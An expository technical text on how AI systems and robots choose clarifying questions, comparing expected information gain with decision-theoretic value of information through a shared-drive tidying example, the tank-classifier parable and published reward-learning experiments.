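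They tested this with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people working with a physical robot. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each method, without knowing which method had chosen each one. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. This preference is more convincing than the ease ratings, because a method can produce simple questions that teach the robot nothing, but the samples were small.

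A question is "easy" here if the answer model can confidently predict the answer once the goal is known. A long and confusing question isn't penalized unless the model predicts more errors for it, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of this model limits their approach. In the shared drive example, if the assistant assumes perfect answers to Q3 when the user is wrong 10% of the time, it expects to gain 0.469 bits but gains 0.211 on average.

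How much a question can reveal also depends on the answers it offers. A question with two possible answers can provide at most 1 bit, less than the 1.47 bits of uncertainty about the whole goal on the shared drive. A single question offering all four combinations of sorting order and treatment of the drafts would resolve all of that uncertainty if the user answered correctly. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people move a slider to show how strongly they preferred one movement to another. They kept the same information-gain formula but changed the answer model to one in which people place the slider with some random error. Their two user studies suggested that robots learned more effectively from sliders than from plain choices.

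### One question at a time, or several ahead

Most systems choose questions greedily. They ask the question with the largest immediate gain, update their beliefs and repeat. This approach is attractive mainly because planning further ahead takes much more computation. With ten candidate questions and two possible answers to each, scoring the next question involves 20 combinations of question and answer, while looking three questions ahead involves 20³ = 8,000.

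Greedy choice can fail badly when a question is useful only in combination with others. Suppose the shared drive needs one of 64 equally likely layouts, made up of six settings that can each be on or off. The user remembers only whether each setting should be the same as last year. Last year the settings were either all on or all off, with equal probability, and the assistant doesn't know which. It can ask three kinds of question:

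- "Is this the layout you want?", with one of the 64 layouts on screen. The gain is 0.116 bits.
- "Should this setting be the same as last year?" On its own, the answer says nothing about the layout, so the gain is 0.
- "Were the settings on or off last year?" The gain is again 0.

A greedy assistant shows one layout after another and needs about 32 questions on average to identify the right one. An assistant that plans ahead asks about last year first. Each question about a setting then provides a full bit of information, so the assistant identifies the layout after seven questions.

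The example is adapted from a proof by Golovin and colleagues, who show that with n hypotheses the greedy method can need on the order of n / log n times as many questions as the best plan. The greedy assistant fails here because it measures information gain only about the layout. If it also measured gain about last year's settings, all seven useful questions would score 1 bit and it too would finish in seven. But including more unknowns can waste questions in other cases. In another of their examples, the system only needs to know whether one particular hypothesis is true, which a single question would settle. A greedy system that tries to identify the true hypothesis among all n may ask roughly n/2 other questions first.

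Their remedy is to pair hypotheses that would lead to different conclusions, then choose the question expected to break up the most pairs by ruling out at least one hypothesis in each. In the layout example, asking about last year breaks up 75% of the pairs, while showing a layout breaks up about 5% on average, so the greedy method starts with a useful question. In their simulations with lotteries, a fast version of this rule did better than information gain when the parameters of the economic theories were fixed, and slightly worse when they were uncertain.

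The 63% guarantee for greedy choice also holds for information gain if the system chooses all its questions before hearing any answers. The guarantee relies on diminishing returns, which means that a question adds less the more questions are already in the set. *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions* (2020) notes that information gain has diminishing returns whenever the answers are independent given the unknown, even if nothing is Gaussian. The layout example does not meet this condition, because last year's settings affect several answers and are not part of the unknown.

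The guarantee does not carry over to a conversation in which each question depends on the previous answers. Bıyık and colleagues had applied it to that case, but *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) states that greedy information gain is not necessarily within any constant factor of the best strategy. The noisy version of Q3 shows why returns can increase. Asking the question once gains 0.211 bits. If the answer is "yes", asking a second colleague who makes independent errors at the same rate gains 0.531 bits, because the first answer left the assistant at even odds.

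The same effect can make a system stop too early. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from the gain of each question and stop when the best remaining question has a negative score. Their proof that this is optimal treats later questions as fixed in advance. Suppose only the drafts are still in doubt and each question has a cost equivalent to 0.25 bits. One question about the drafts scores 0.211 − 0.25 = −0.039, so the assistant would stop. But it could ask one colleague, and then ask a second only if the first says "yes", which has probability 0.18. The second question would then gain 0.531 bits, so the plan's expected gain is 0.211 + 0.18 × 0.531 ≈ 0.307 bits. This is slightly more than its expected cost of 1.18 × 0.25 = 0.295 bits, so the plan is worth carrying out.

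Greedy information gain has a performance guarantee when questions are chosen adaptively, people answer without error, and the goal is to identify the exact hypothesis. For yes-or-no questions that take equal effort to answer, it is the same as generalized binary search, which picks the question that divides the remaining probability most evenly. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) shows that this method needs at most (ln(1/p) + 1)² times as many questions as the best plan, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. With 128 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is about 34, so the guarantee limits how badly the method can perform but is too loose to be of much use for a conversation of five or six questions.

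A guarantee also applies only to the score that the system maximises. Volume removal has the diminishing-returns property for adaptive questions that information gain lacks, but Myers and colleagues report that it performs far worse in practice because it picks noisy questions that provide little information. For an assistant talking to people, information gain is probably the better choice, even without the guarantee.

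Planning ahead can also help when the situation changes between experiments. In *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016), a vehicle takes two measurements to locate the source of a contaminant. The greedy method sends the vehicle left, where it can learn the most from the first measurement, but the wind then blows the plume right and the vehicle has to follow. The planning method sends the vehicle right from the start. Its expected reward is 0.15, compared with 0.07 for the greedy method, although part of the difference comes from a penalty for moving. An assistant that can ask its questions in any order with little extra burden would gain less from planning.

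More recent methods do the planning during training. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) describes training a neural network to choose each experiment based on earlier experiments and their results. The training objective is the total information gained over the sequence, so the network can learn to choose an experiment that reveals little by itself if it makes later ones more informative.

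## The value of an answer for the decision at hand

An answer helps an assistant only if it could change what the assistant does. The value of information measures how much the assistant expects to gain from that change. In the shared drive example, the question about the drafts has a much higher value of information than the question about sorting.

### Working backwards from the action

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) treats the choice of an experiment as the first step in a longer decision. The experimenter chooses an experiment, sees the result, chooses an action and receives a payoff that depends on the unknown. To find the best experiment, the experimenter works backward, starting with the best action for each possible result.

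Write U(x, g) for the utility of action x if the goal is g. If the assistant acts now, the most it can expect is

V(now) = maxₓ Σ_g P(g) U(x, g).

If it asks question q first, it can choose a different action for each answer a, so it expects

V(after q) = Σₐ P(a | q) maxₓ Σ_g P(g | a, q) U(x, g).

The value of information is the difference:

value(q) = V(after q) − V(now).

The assistant then subtracts the burden of asking, which includes the overseer's time and attention. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no question has a positive net value. This rule assumes that the burden of asking and the utility of the outcome are in the same units and are additive, as Raiffa and Schlaifer assume for a large part of their book. The assumption fails if an overseer who has answered six questions is annoyed enough to reject good work.

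Ronald Howard applied the idea to a company bidding for a contract in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The company's own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and the lowest bidder wins. Without further information the company should bid 1.25, for an expected profit of about 0.281. Learning its own cost exactly would add only 0.010 to that profit, while learning the rival bid would add 0.281. Learning both would add 0.302, slightly more than the two separate values combined.

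On the shared drive, deleting the drafts has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and leaving them has an expected utility of 0. An assistant that acts now therefore deletes them, and V(now) = 4. If the user answers Q3 correctly, the assistant deletes the drafts only when nobody needs them, and its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The value of Q3 is therefore 9 − 4 = 5.

If the user answers wrongly 10% of the time, the assistant still deletes the drafts after hearing that nobody needs them, which adds 0.81 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 7.6 to the expected value. After a "yes", the chance that someone needs the drafts is 50%. Deleting them would give −20 on average, so the assistant keeps them, which adds 0. The expected value is therefore 7.6 with the question and 4 without it, so the question is worth 3.6.

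| Question | Expected information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Q1: is the odd note clutter? | 0 | 0 |
| Q2: by date or by client? | 1 | 0 |
| Q3: does anyone need the drafts? | 0.469 | 5 |
| Q3 with 10% errors | 0.211 | 3.6 |

The two criteria rank Q2 and Q3 in opposite orders. An assistant that can ask only one question and maximises information gain would ask about the sorting order. It would then delete the drafts, with a 10% chance of destroying something a colleague needs.

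Q2 is worth nothing because the user can switch the sorting order later without any loss. REVOIR, a method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, accounts for such later corrections by including what the assistant could gain from them in the value of acting. Q3 would also lose most of its value if the assistant moved the drafts to a recycle bin, so that a mistake had a utility of −2 instead of −50. Acting now would then be worth 8.8, and Q3 only 0.2.

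An answer can also matter because it gives permission. In *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), the one-step value of a question depends on what the assistant is authorised to do as well as on what it believes. The reply "yes, delete them" may be exactly what the assistant expected, but it still allows the assistant to do something it otherwise could not. If an answer would not change the assistant's beliefs, its authority or the value of later actions, asking for it cannot have a positive value.

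### Why a free answer cannot hurt on average

For a Bayesian assistant with a correct model and free questions, the value of information is never negative. Let x* be the best action before asking. The assistant can still take x* whatever the answer, so the best action after the answer is at least as good. The revised beliefs, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to the current beliefs. The expected utility of taking x* regardless of the answer is therefore still V(now), so V(after q) cannot be lower. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) uses the same argument for search programs that decide which calculation to run next before returning a result.

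A particular answer can still lower the expected utility. In the version of Q3 with errors, a "yes" lowers it from 4 to 0. DeGroot discusses such cases in *Changes in Utility as Information*, where the observed change in utility can be negative even though the expected change cannot. The assistant is still better off for having asked, because it has avoided a deletion that it now expects to be worth −20.

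The proof also depends on the assistant's model of the answers. Suppose the assistant believes every answer to Q3, but the user is wrong with probability e. Its actual expected utility after asking is 9 − 14e, which is less than the 4 it would get without asking if the user is wrong more than 36% of the time. An assistant that knew the error rate was this high would delete the drafts whatever the user said, so a free question would do no harm.

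### An upper limit on the value of any question

The expected value of perfect information is what the assistant would gain from learning the goal with certainty before acting:

EVPI = Σ_g P(g) maxₓ U(x, g) − V(now).

In the shared drive example, this is 9 − 4 = 5. A correct answer to Q3 achieves this value, so no other question can be worth more. If the penalty for interrupting the user exceeds 5, the assistant can act without scoring any questions.

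In the MIT lecture *Information Collection*, de Neufville recommends calculating this limit because a full analysis is tedious and relies on many guessed probabilities. Calculating the limit requires beliefs and utilities, but not a model of how the question will be answered.

The value of perfect information is simple to calculate when a correct choice earns a reward R and every wrong choice earns nothing. If the assistant is 90% sure of its best guess, perfect information is worth 0.1 × R. Two equally confident assistants can therefore differ greatly in how much they gain from asking another question, because R may be much larger for one than for the other.

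### Information gain as one decision among many

The expected value of perfect information also works as a measure of uncertainty. If the probability that someone needs the drafts is p, it equals the smaller of 50p and 10(1 − p). It is zero when the assistant is certain whether someone needs them, and it peaks at p = 1/6, where deleting and leaving the drafts are equally good. Entropy peaks at p = 1/2 instead. The value of a question is exactly the average amount by which its answer reduces this expected value. For Q3 with errors, the expected value falls from 5 to an average of 1.4, which gives 3.6 again.

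DeGroot introduced the general idea of an uncertainty function in 1962. Such a function assigns a non-negative number to any set of beliefs, is zero when those beliefs are certain, and never rises on average when new information arrives. In *Uncertainty functionals revisited*, Bect and Zhu (2026) recount DeGroot's proof that a function never rises on average exactly when it is concave, provided the list of possibilities is finite. They show that concavity is not sufficient when there are infinitely many possibilities.

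Conversely, every suitably regular function of this kind comes from some decision problem, so anyone who picks a measure of uncertainty is implicitly picking a decision problem too. *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies* (2022) applies this connection by building measures of uncertainty from a chosen set of actions and a loss.

For entropy, the decision is what probabilities to report. Suppose the assistant's only task is to state a probability r(g) for each goal, and its utility is log₂ r(g) for the goal that turns out to be true. Its best report is what it actually believes, with an expected utility of

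Σ_g P(g) log₂ P(g) = −H(G).

A question then raises the expected utility by the expected information gain, which is H(G) minus the expected entropy after the answer. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) established this connection. Forecasters paid by a logarithmic score face the same decision, and *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a blog post about prediction markets, shows that they earn a fixed price for each bit.

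The logarithm follows from requiring that the score reward honest reports and depend only on the probability given to what turned out to be true. McCutcheon (2019), in *In favor of logarithmic scoring*, shows that only the logarithmic score meets both requirements, without assuming differentiability as an earlier proof did. These requirements are better suited to reporting a scientific conclusion than to deciding on an action, such as whether an assistant should delete files.

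Other utilities lead to other design criteria. Huan and colleagues note that, for estimating the weights of a linear model with Gaussian beliefs and errors, the best design under a squared-error penalty is A-optimal. The penalty can also count errors in some directions more heavily, so a designer could penalize errors in the weight on drafts more than errors in the weight on sorting.

The next table gives scores for correctly answered questions in four tasks. The quadratic score corresponds to the uncertainty function 1 − Σp², which has the same form as volume removal.

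| What the assistant has to do | Value of Q2 | Value of Q3 |
|---|---|---|
| Report its beliefs, for a logarithmic score | 1 | 0.469 |
| Report its beliefs, for a quadratic score | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Name the whole goal, earning 1 if right | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Tidy the drive | 0 | 5 |

Q2 wins the first three tasks because none of them depends on what happens to the drafts. Tuisov proves that choosing by information gain can select an option worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available value.

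Tuisov shows that when the possible losses are bounded, an observation that carries little information about what determines the loss can't have much value. An assistant could therefore use information gain to discard low-value questions like Q1 before doing the longer calculation. But the cut-off has to depend on how large the losses could be. Suppose the chance that someone needs the drafts is only 0.001, but deleting them would cost 5,000. Q3 then provides just 0.011 bits but is still worth 5.

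The terminology can hide the difference between the two criteria. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding questions that bear on a larger forecast, defines "value of information" as the expected fall in entropy. This is expected information gain, which includes no utilities beyond the implicit logarithmic score.

### A language model that applies the rule

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an assistant that uses the net value rule when talking to people. A language model supplies the beliefs and the answer model, while the researchers set the utilities and the cost of asking. Each turn has four steps:

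1. The model assigns a probability to each candidate goal and proposes a few questions with a limited set of answers.
2. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each candidate goal would answer. Averaging over the goals gives the probability of each answer.
3. The model imagines hearing each answer and estimates the probabilities of the goals again. The program finds the best action under these new beliefs.
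4. The program averages the resulting utilities, subtracts V(now) and the cost of asking, and asks the question with the highest score. If no score is above zero, it acts.

Step 3 differs from standard theory because the model estimates its new beliefs from the conversation instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule. Averaged over the possible answers, these estimates may not equal its current beliefs, so the calculated value of a question can be too high or even negative.

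Dong and colleagues tested the method in four domains with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, two models from 2025. In one, the assistant had to guess an animal from a list of 100, for a reward of 1. In another, it had to identify one of 15 medical conditions, for a reward of 10. In a third, it had to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, given five earlier choices. In the last, it had to buy a product online after the researchers had removed details such as size or colour from the request.

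They compared the rule with four alternatives:

- never asking;
- asking a fixed number of questions;
- letting the model judge when it was ready to act;
- asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

They report that the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without any tuning of its own.

With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, the rule scored 14.14 on the animal and medical tasks combined, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. The scores correspond to ten animal games plus one diagnosis. But an assistant that always asked 20 questions about the animal and ten about the patient scored 14.40, since the low cost gave little reason to stop early. At a cost of 0.05, stopping early mattered more, and the rule scored 9.07 against 8.30 for always asking ten questions.

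The count of 18 seems to treat small shortfalls as matches. For example, in the shopping task with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.05, never asking scored 0.54 and the rule scored 0.52. The flight task gives clearer evidence that the rule helps. With GPT-4.1, the rule earned a reward of 0.36 after an average of 1.5 questions, while an assistant that asked a fixed number of questions needed four to earn the same reward.

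Dong and colleagues also varied the cost for Gemini-2.5-Flash on the combined animal and medical tasks:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

In theory, an assistant with accurate beliefs should not produce the result in the last row. It asks only when it expects to gain, so on average it should do no worse than one that never asks. The model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses, which carried ten times the reward.

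Two sample conversations, each with a penalty of 0.05 per question, show how the stakes affect when the assistant stops asking. In the medical conversation, the model was 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis after nine questions. A 90% threshold would have ended the questioning there, but under the rule the estimated value of another question was 0.70, so the model continued and had the right diagnosis after 13 questions. In the animal game, the rule stopped after about eight questions, with 55% confidence in the right answer, while the threshold method continued to 17. At 90% confidence, perfect information is worth 1 for the diagnosis and 0.1 for the animal, so the higher stakes justify more questions.

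This behaviour follows from the rewards of 1 and 10 that the researchers chose. With a reward of 1 for the diagnosis, the assistant would have had much less reason to continue. The experiments therefore test whether a model can act on stated utilities, which is easier than working out an overseer's utilities.

### When the utilities are unknown or wrong

People rarely say how bad a mistake would be, let alone put a number on it, but a rough figure is often enough. If deleting drafts that someone needs carries a loss of L instead of 50, Q3 is worth the smaller of L/10 and 9. When asking carries a loss of 1, the assistant should ask for any L above 10, whether the true figure is 50 or 500.

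Utilities are hard to avoid altogether. An assistant that chooses questions by information gain still has to decide when to stop asking, so someone has to say how many bits of information justify taking a minute of the user's time. Most users would probably find it easier to say how upset they would be about losing the drafts.

A language model can also estimate the utilities. REVOIR uses one to score each possible action against each possible intent. In simulated household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than choosing questions by information gain. Some tasks don't require an estimate. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses a benchmark in which a solver calculates how much each missing fact could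 change the best decision.

A confident but wrong estimate of utility is more dangerous than a vague one. Suppose the assistant is sure that deleting needed drafts has a utility of −5, when the true utility is −50. It then values Q3 at 0.5. If asking reduces utility by 1, the assistant deletes the drafts without asking and loses the chance to discover its mistake. The true expected utility of deleting them is 4, whereas asking would have given 9 − 1 = 8.

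Information gain has an advantage here because it doesn't use the utility, so it still gives Q3 0.469 bits. But it doesn't protect against false certainty about the facts. If the assistant is certain that nobody needs the drafts, every uncertainty function is zero and no question about them appears worthwhile.

A partial remedy is to treat the utility as uncertain. If the assistant assigns probability w to a loss of 50 and probability 1 − w to a loss of 5, Q3 is worth 0.5 + 4.5w. If asking lowers utility by 1, the assistant asks whenever w is above about 11%. A modest doubt about the stakes is therefore enough to prompt the question, provided the assistant has considered the larger loss.

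### When later uses are unknown

The value of information depends only on the decisions included in the model. Suppose the assistant will print labels for the folders next month, and using the wrong sorting order will waste 12. If the model includes this decision, Q2 is worth 0.5 × 12 = 6, which is more than Q3 is worth.

*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) examines how extra decisions affect the value of information. If a later decision is separate from the first and their utilities add, including it never makes an answer less valuable. A calculation that leaves out later uses of an answer therefore tends to underestimate the value of asking. It underestimates some questions more than others, so it can also rank them incorrectly.

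An assistant in regular contact with its user can often wait and ask about the labels next month. The problem is more serious when the chance to ask comes long before the decisions. A developer paying people to compare responses for a reward model can't list every choice the model will later influence, and an agent about to work overnight may not be able to reach its user until morning.

Bernardo argues for information gain on the grounds that scientists usually can't say what their results will be worth, so they can reasonably choose the experiment they expect to improve their beliefs the most. Later decisions will start from those beliefs, which makes information gain a sensible default when nobody can list the decisions.

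The default measure, expected information gain, still depends on how finely the assistant describes the goal. Suppose it splits "by client" into eight equally likely versions, one for each colour scheme. A question that settles both the order and the colours now provides 2.5 bits instead of 1. If the user doesn't care about colours, the extra 1.5 bits don't change the value of information.

Some questions can be compared without utilities. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) describes an ordering due to David Blackwell. One experiment is at least as good as another for every decision if its results, with some added randomness, could reproduce the results of the other. A correct answer to Q3 is therefore always at least as good as an answer with 10% errors, because the assistant could add the errors itself. This ordering doesn't rank Q2 against Q3,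 so which question is better depends on the decision.

Information gain can also identify useful questions that have no value individually. Suppose the assistant can ask only colleagues who are wrong about the drafts 40% of the time. It would delete the drafts whatever one colleague said, so a single question is worth 0, although it provides about 0.01 bits. If two colleagues independently say that someone needs the drafts, the probability that someone does rises to 20% and the assistant leaves them alone, so the pair of questions is worth 0.36. An assistant that calculates value one question at a time would never ask the first question, even if asking had almost no downside, whereas one that plans both questions together would see the benefit.

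A compromise is to measure information gain only about unknowns that affect the assistant's actions, or about which policy is best. In the shared drive example, the relevant unknown concerns the drafts, so Q3 ranks first, and the assistant doesn't need an exact figure for the damage to rank it there.

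## When to ask about the goal rather than about labels

A system that learns from examples usually asks for more by showing the overseer a photograph or a file and asking how to classify it. This is a label query if the system chose the question to settle that case or others like it, and a goal query if it chose the question to distinguish between goals the overseer might have. A goal query can also be general, such as "Are you looking for tanks?", but when it is about a single photograph, it may look the same as a label query to the person answering.

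### The tank classifier

An old story in machine learning shows how labels can fail to convey a goal. In the version told in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, a neural network was trained to detect tanks hiding in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives another version, about a US army network for telling Soviet tanks from American ones.

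The story is probably a legend. Arbital calls it a fable, Taylor and colleagues call it a parable, and the two versions differ on what the network was for. But similar mistakes do seem to happen. Taylor and colleagues report a conversation with the computer scientist Tom Dietterich about a laboratory classifier that identified types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. Staff had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days, and the classifier was using the size of the bubbles in the slides.

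Arbital considers what would happen if the tank network could ask questions. Brightness is a simple concept, so the network would probably learn it first. It would then look for the exact boundary by showing the user pictures of medium brightness. The user, who is looking for tanks and sees none, would say "no" to each, and the network would learn to accept only very bright pictures.

Suppose the learner considers only ten brightness thresholds, all equally likely. It can ask about an empty field of medium brightness, which five thresholds classify as "yes" and five as "no". Or it can ask about a tank on a cloudy day, which all ten classify as "no". The table gives each question's expected information gain in bits, first for this learner and then for one that gives half its probability to "the user wants tanks" and divides the rest equally among the thresholds.

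| Beliefs | Empty field, medium brightness | Tank on a cloudy day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten thresholds only | 1 | 0 |
| "Tank" 0.5, each threshold 0.05 | 0.811 | 1 |

If the learner considers only thresholds, asking about the cloudy tank scores zero because every threshold predicts the same answer. The learner asks about empty fields instead, and after three or four "no" answers only the highest threshold remains. Its entropy has fallen from 3.32 bits to zero, but it still hasn't learned that the user wants tanks.

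The cloudy tank is the better question whenever "tank" has a probability above one third. If the probability is only 0.1, the empty field scores 0.993 and the cloudy tank 0.469, so the learner starts with the field. Each "no" rules out some thresholds and makes "tank" more likely, and the learner's third question is about the cloudy tank. If the learner measured information gain only about which concept the user has in mind, it would ask about the cloudy tank first, since the tank would score 0.469 and the field 0.093. Considering only the goal therefore saves two questions here, provided "tank" is among the hypotheses.

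Taylor and colleagues describe a learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the data and asks about pictures on which these hypotheses disagree. They warn that it needs "the right variables", such as one for how relevant the light is, and that these are hard to find in practice. A comment under the Arbital article objects that a fairly sophisticated system could predict what people would say about a cloudy tank, and that the difficulty is therefore motivation rather than learning. The reply is that a system that has to learn by induction what a user is or wants can't assume it has already solved that problem. Large language models strengthen the objection, since they would probably think of tanks immediately.

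### Label queries that reveal the goal

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested a real version of the tank problem. The Waterbirds dataset contains photographs of land birds and water birds, edited so that 95% of the birds appear against the matching background. A model can therefore get most of the training labels right from the background alone.

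The models chose which photographs people should label next using one of the simplest rules available: pick the photograph whose most likely label has the lowest probability. This rule is based only on the label and has no explicit list of goals. Yet models already trained on a large collection of other images picked far more mismatched photographs, such as water birds on land, than random selection would. On a test set with balanced backgrounds, their accuracy was 11 percentage points higher than with random selection, and they needed a fifth as many labels to reach random selection's final accuracy. Models without this pretraining gained nothing from choosing their own questions, or did worse.

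The pretrained models seem to have succeeded because they already represented birds and backgrounds as separate features. When the two conflicted, the models were uncertain about the label, and asking for it revealed which feature mattered. The saving was smaller on three other datasets, where random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels.

The result also depended on the photographs available. About one in twenty of the Waterbirds training photographs showed a mismatch between bird and background, so the learner had informative cases to choose from. The photographs in the tank story included no tanks on cloudy days, so a learner would have had to create such a picture or find one elsewhere to ask the useful question.

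### What the answer should settle

A system can ask questions to learn a single label, the labels of many future cases, every detail of the overseer's preferences, or only the details that affect behaviour.

| What the system wants to know | How it scores a question |
|---|---|
| The label of one case | Uncertainty about that label |
| The labels of a known set of future cases | Expected predictive information gain |
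| Every parameter of the reward function | Expected information gain about the parameters |
| The goal, ignoring differences that never change behaviour | Maximum regret, or information about differences between plans |

Expected predictive information gain measures how much the label of one case would help to predict the labels of others:

EPIG(x) = E[H(y* | x*)] − E[H(y* | x*, x, y)].

Here x is the case the system might ask about and y is its label. The system draws a future case x* at random from those it expects to meet, and y* is that case's label. The formula averages over future cases and possible answers.

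In the tank problem, suppose "tank" has probability one half, and one future picture in ten shows a tank on a cloudy day while the rest look like the training pictures. Asking about a cloudy tank then scores 0.1 bits, and asking about an empty field of medium brightness scores 0.031 bits. If the unusual tenth shows those empty fields instead, the cloudy tank scores 0.031 bits and the field scores 0.081 bits, so the field is the better question. Under this criterion, a question about the goal is valuable only to the extent that the goal affects future labels.

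*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows that information about a model's parameters can differ greatly from information about its predictions. In one example, the user is modelling a smooth curve but needs predictions only between 0 and 1. Measurements at widely spaced points far from this interval can provide unlimited information about the curve but almost none about the part the user needs. In the paper's experiments, choosing questions for information about the parameters also led to less accurate predictions as the pool of unlabelled cases grew, because a larger pool contains more obscure cases. Choosing questions for information about the predictions did better across a range of datasets, especially when much of the pool was irrelevant.

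*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the criterion to a 1992 paper by David MacKay, who called it mean marginal information gain. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) uses a simpler form for Gaussian processes, in which the remaining uncertainty does not depend on the answer.

### Learning the whole reward function

When nobody knows which cases will come up, it can make sense to learn everything about the overseer's preferences. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is setting up an assistant to buy flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the assistant's reward function until it picks the right flight, a $7 non-stop, from a training list. The assistant never picked an overnight flight during training, so Alice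 forgot to penalise them, and it buys a cheap overnight flight from the next list.

Their method asks Alice to choose between reward functions instead of leaving her to write one. If the true reward is r, the chance that she picks the candidate w is proportional to

exp(β × the true reward of the behaviour that w produces in training),

where a larger β means that she chooses more reliably. With this answer model, the system picks the set of candidates that gives the highest expected information gain about r. In the example it offers two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight on the list, but Alice's choice of the $8 flight shows that overnight travel matters more to her than the price difference. Her original reward function revealed only which flight was best.

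Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on flight shopping and grid navigation. After as few as five questions, asking the designer to pick from even small, randomly chosen sets of candidate reward functions led to better choices in new environments than asking for the best one from the full list. Choosing the sets by information gain improved the results substantially. But the method can't learn how much the designer cares about a feature that never appears in the training environment. When the learner assumed a linear reward but the true reward was non-linear, its uncertainty became low but it still chose badly.

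### Ignoring differences that don't affect behaviour

Learning every parameter can waste questions, because many different parameters lead to the same behaviour. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) proposed comparing the best behaviours under different goals instead. If P is a robot's best path under one goal and Q is its best path under another, the regret of P is P's cost under Q's goal divided by Q's cost under that same goal. The method adds the regrets of P and Q, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of the two goals, and shows the user the pair of paths with the highest score.

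The same idea works on the shared drive if regret is the difference in utility between two plans, as in a later version of the rule. The regret between two goals that differ only in sorting order is zero, because the user can switch the order without losing any utility. Two goals that differ only over the drafts have a combined regret of 10 + 50 = 60, and multiplying by their probabilities gives 60 × 0.45 × 0.05 = 1.35. The assistant would therefore show the user the same drive with and without the drafts.

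Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain in three simulated tasks. In a simple driving task with four features, the two methods did about equally well, although information gain estimated the parameters more accurately. With more features, maximum regret did better. In a task where a robot had to cross a space with 18 areas that a user might want it to use or avoid, almost all the maximum-regret runs found the right path within five questions, while information gain still had an average error of about 15% after eight. In the simple driving task, simulated users also chose correctly more often with maximum-regret questions (94% compared with 84%), because the two paths differed more in how well they fit the user's preferences.

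Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the restriction to comparisons between whole plans. Their method has two steps:

1. From a set of policies that might be best, it picks the two whose difference in expected total reward is most uncertain.
2. It asks the question whose answer is expected to reveal most about that difference.

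In one illustration, a robot can collect food for a person but doesn't know which foods the person likes. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods.

The saving was large in simulations of robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table shows how much reward the learned behaviour lost, compared with the best behaviour, after 20 questions.

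| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Lindner and colleagues, policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Lindner and colleagues, policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the whole reward did no better here than choosing them at random, because many of the questions were about parts of the corridor that didn't matter for finding a good policy. The new method took about 40 hours to run with frequent updates, compared with two or three hours for the others. It was less consistent on a set of standard robot-movement tasks, where it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few.

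Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify which differences matter. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is higher when two reward functions w and w′ agree more closely in the relevant respect. The score of a question q is

Σₐ E[P(a | w, q) P(a | w′, q) f(w, w′)] / P(a | q),

where w and w′ are independent draws from the system's current beliefs. This is the agreement the system expects between two plausible reward functions after it hears the answer. With a suitable choice of f, the score reduces to information gain about the parameters.

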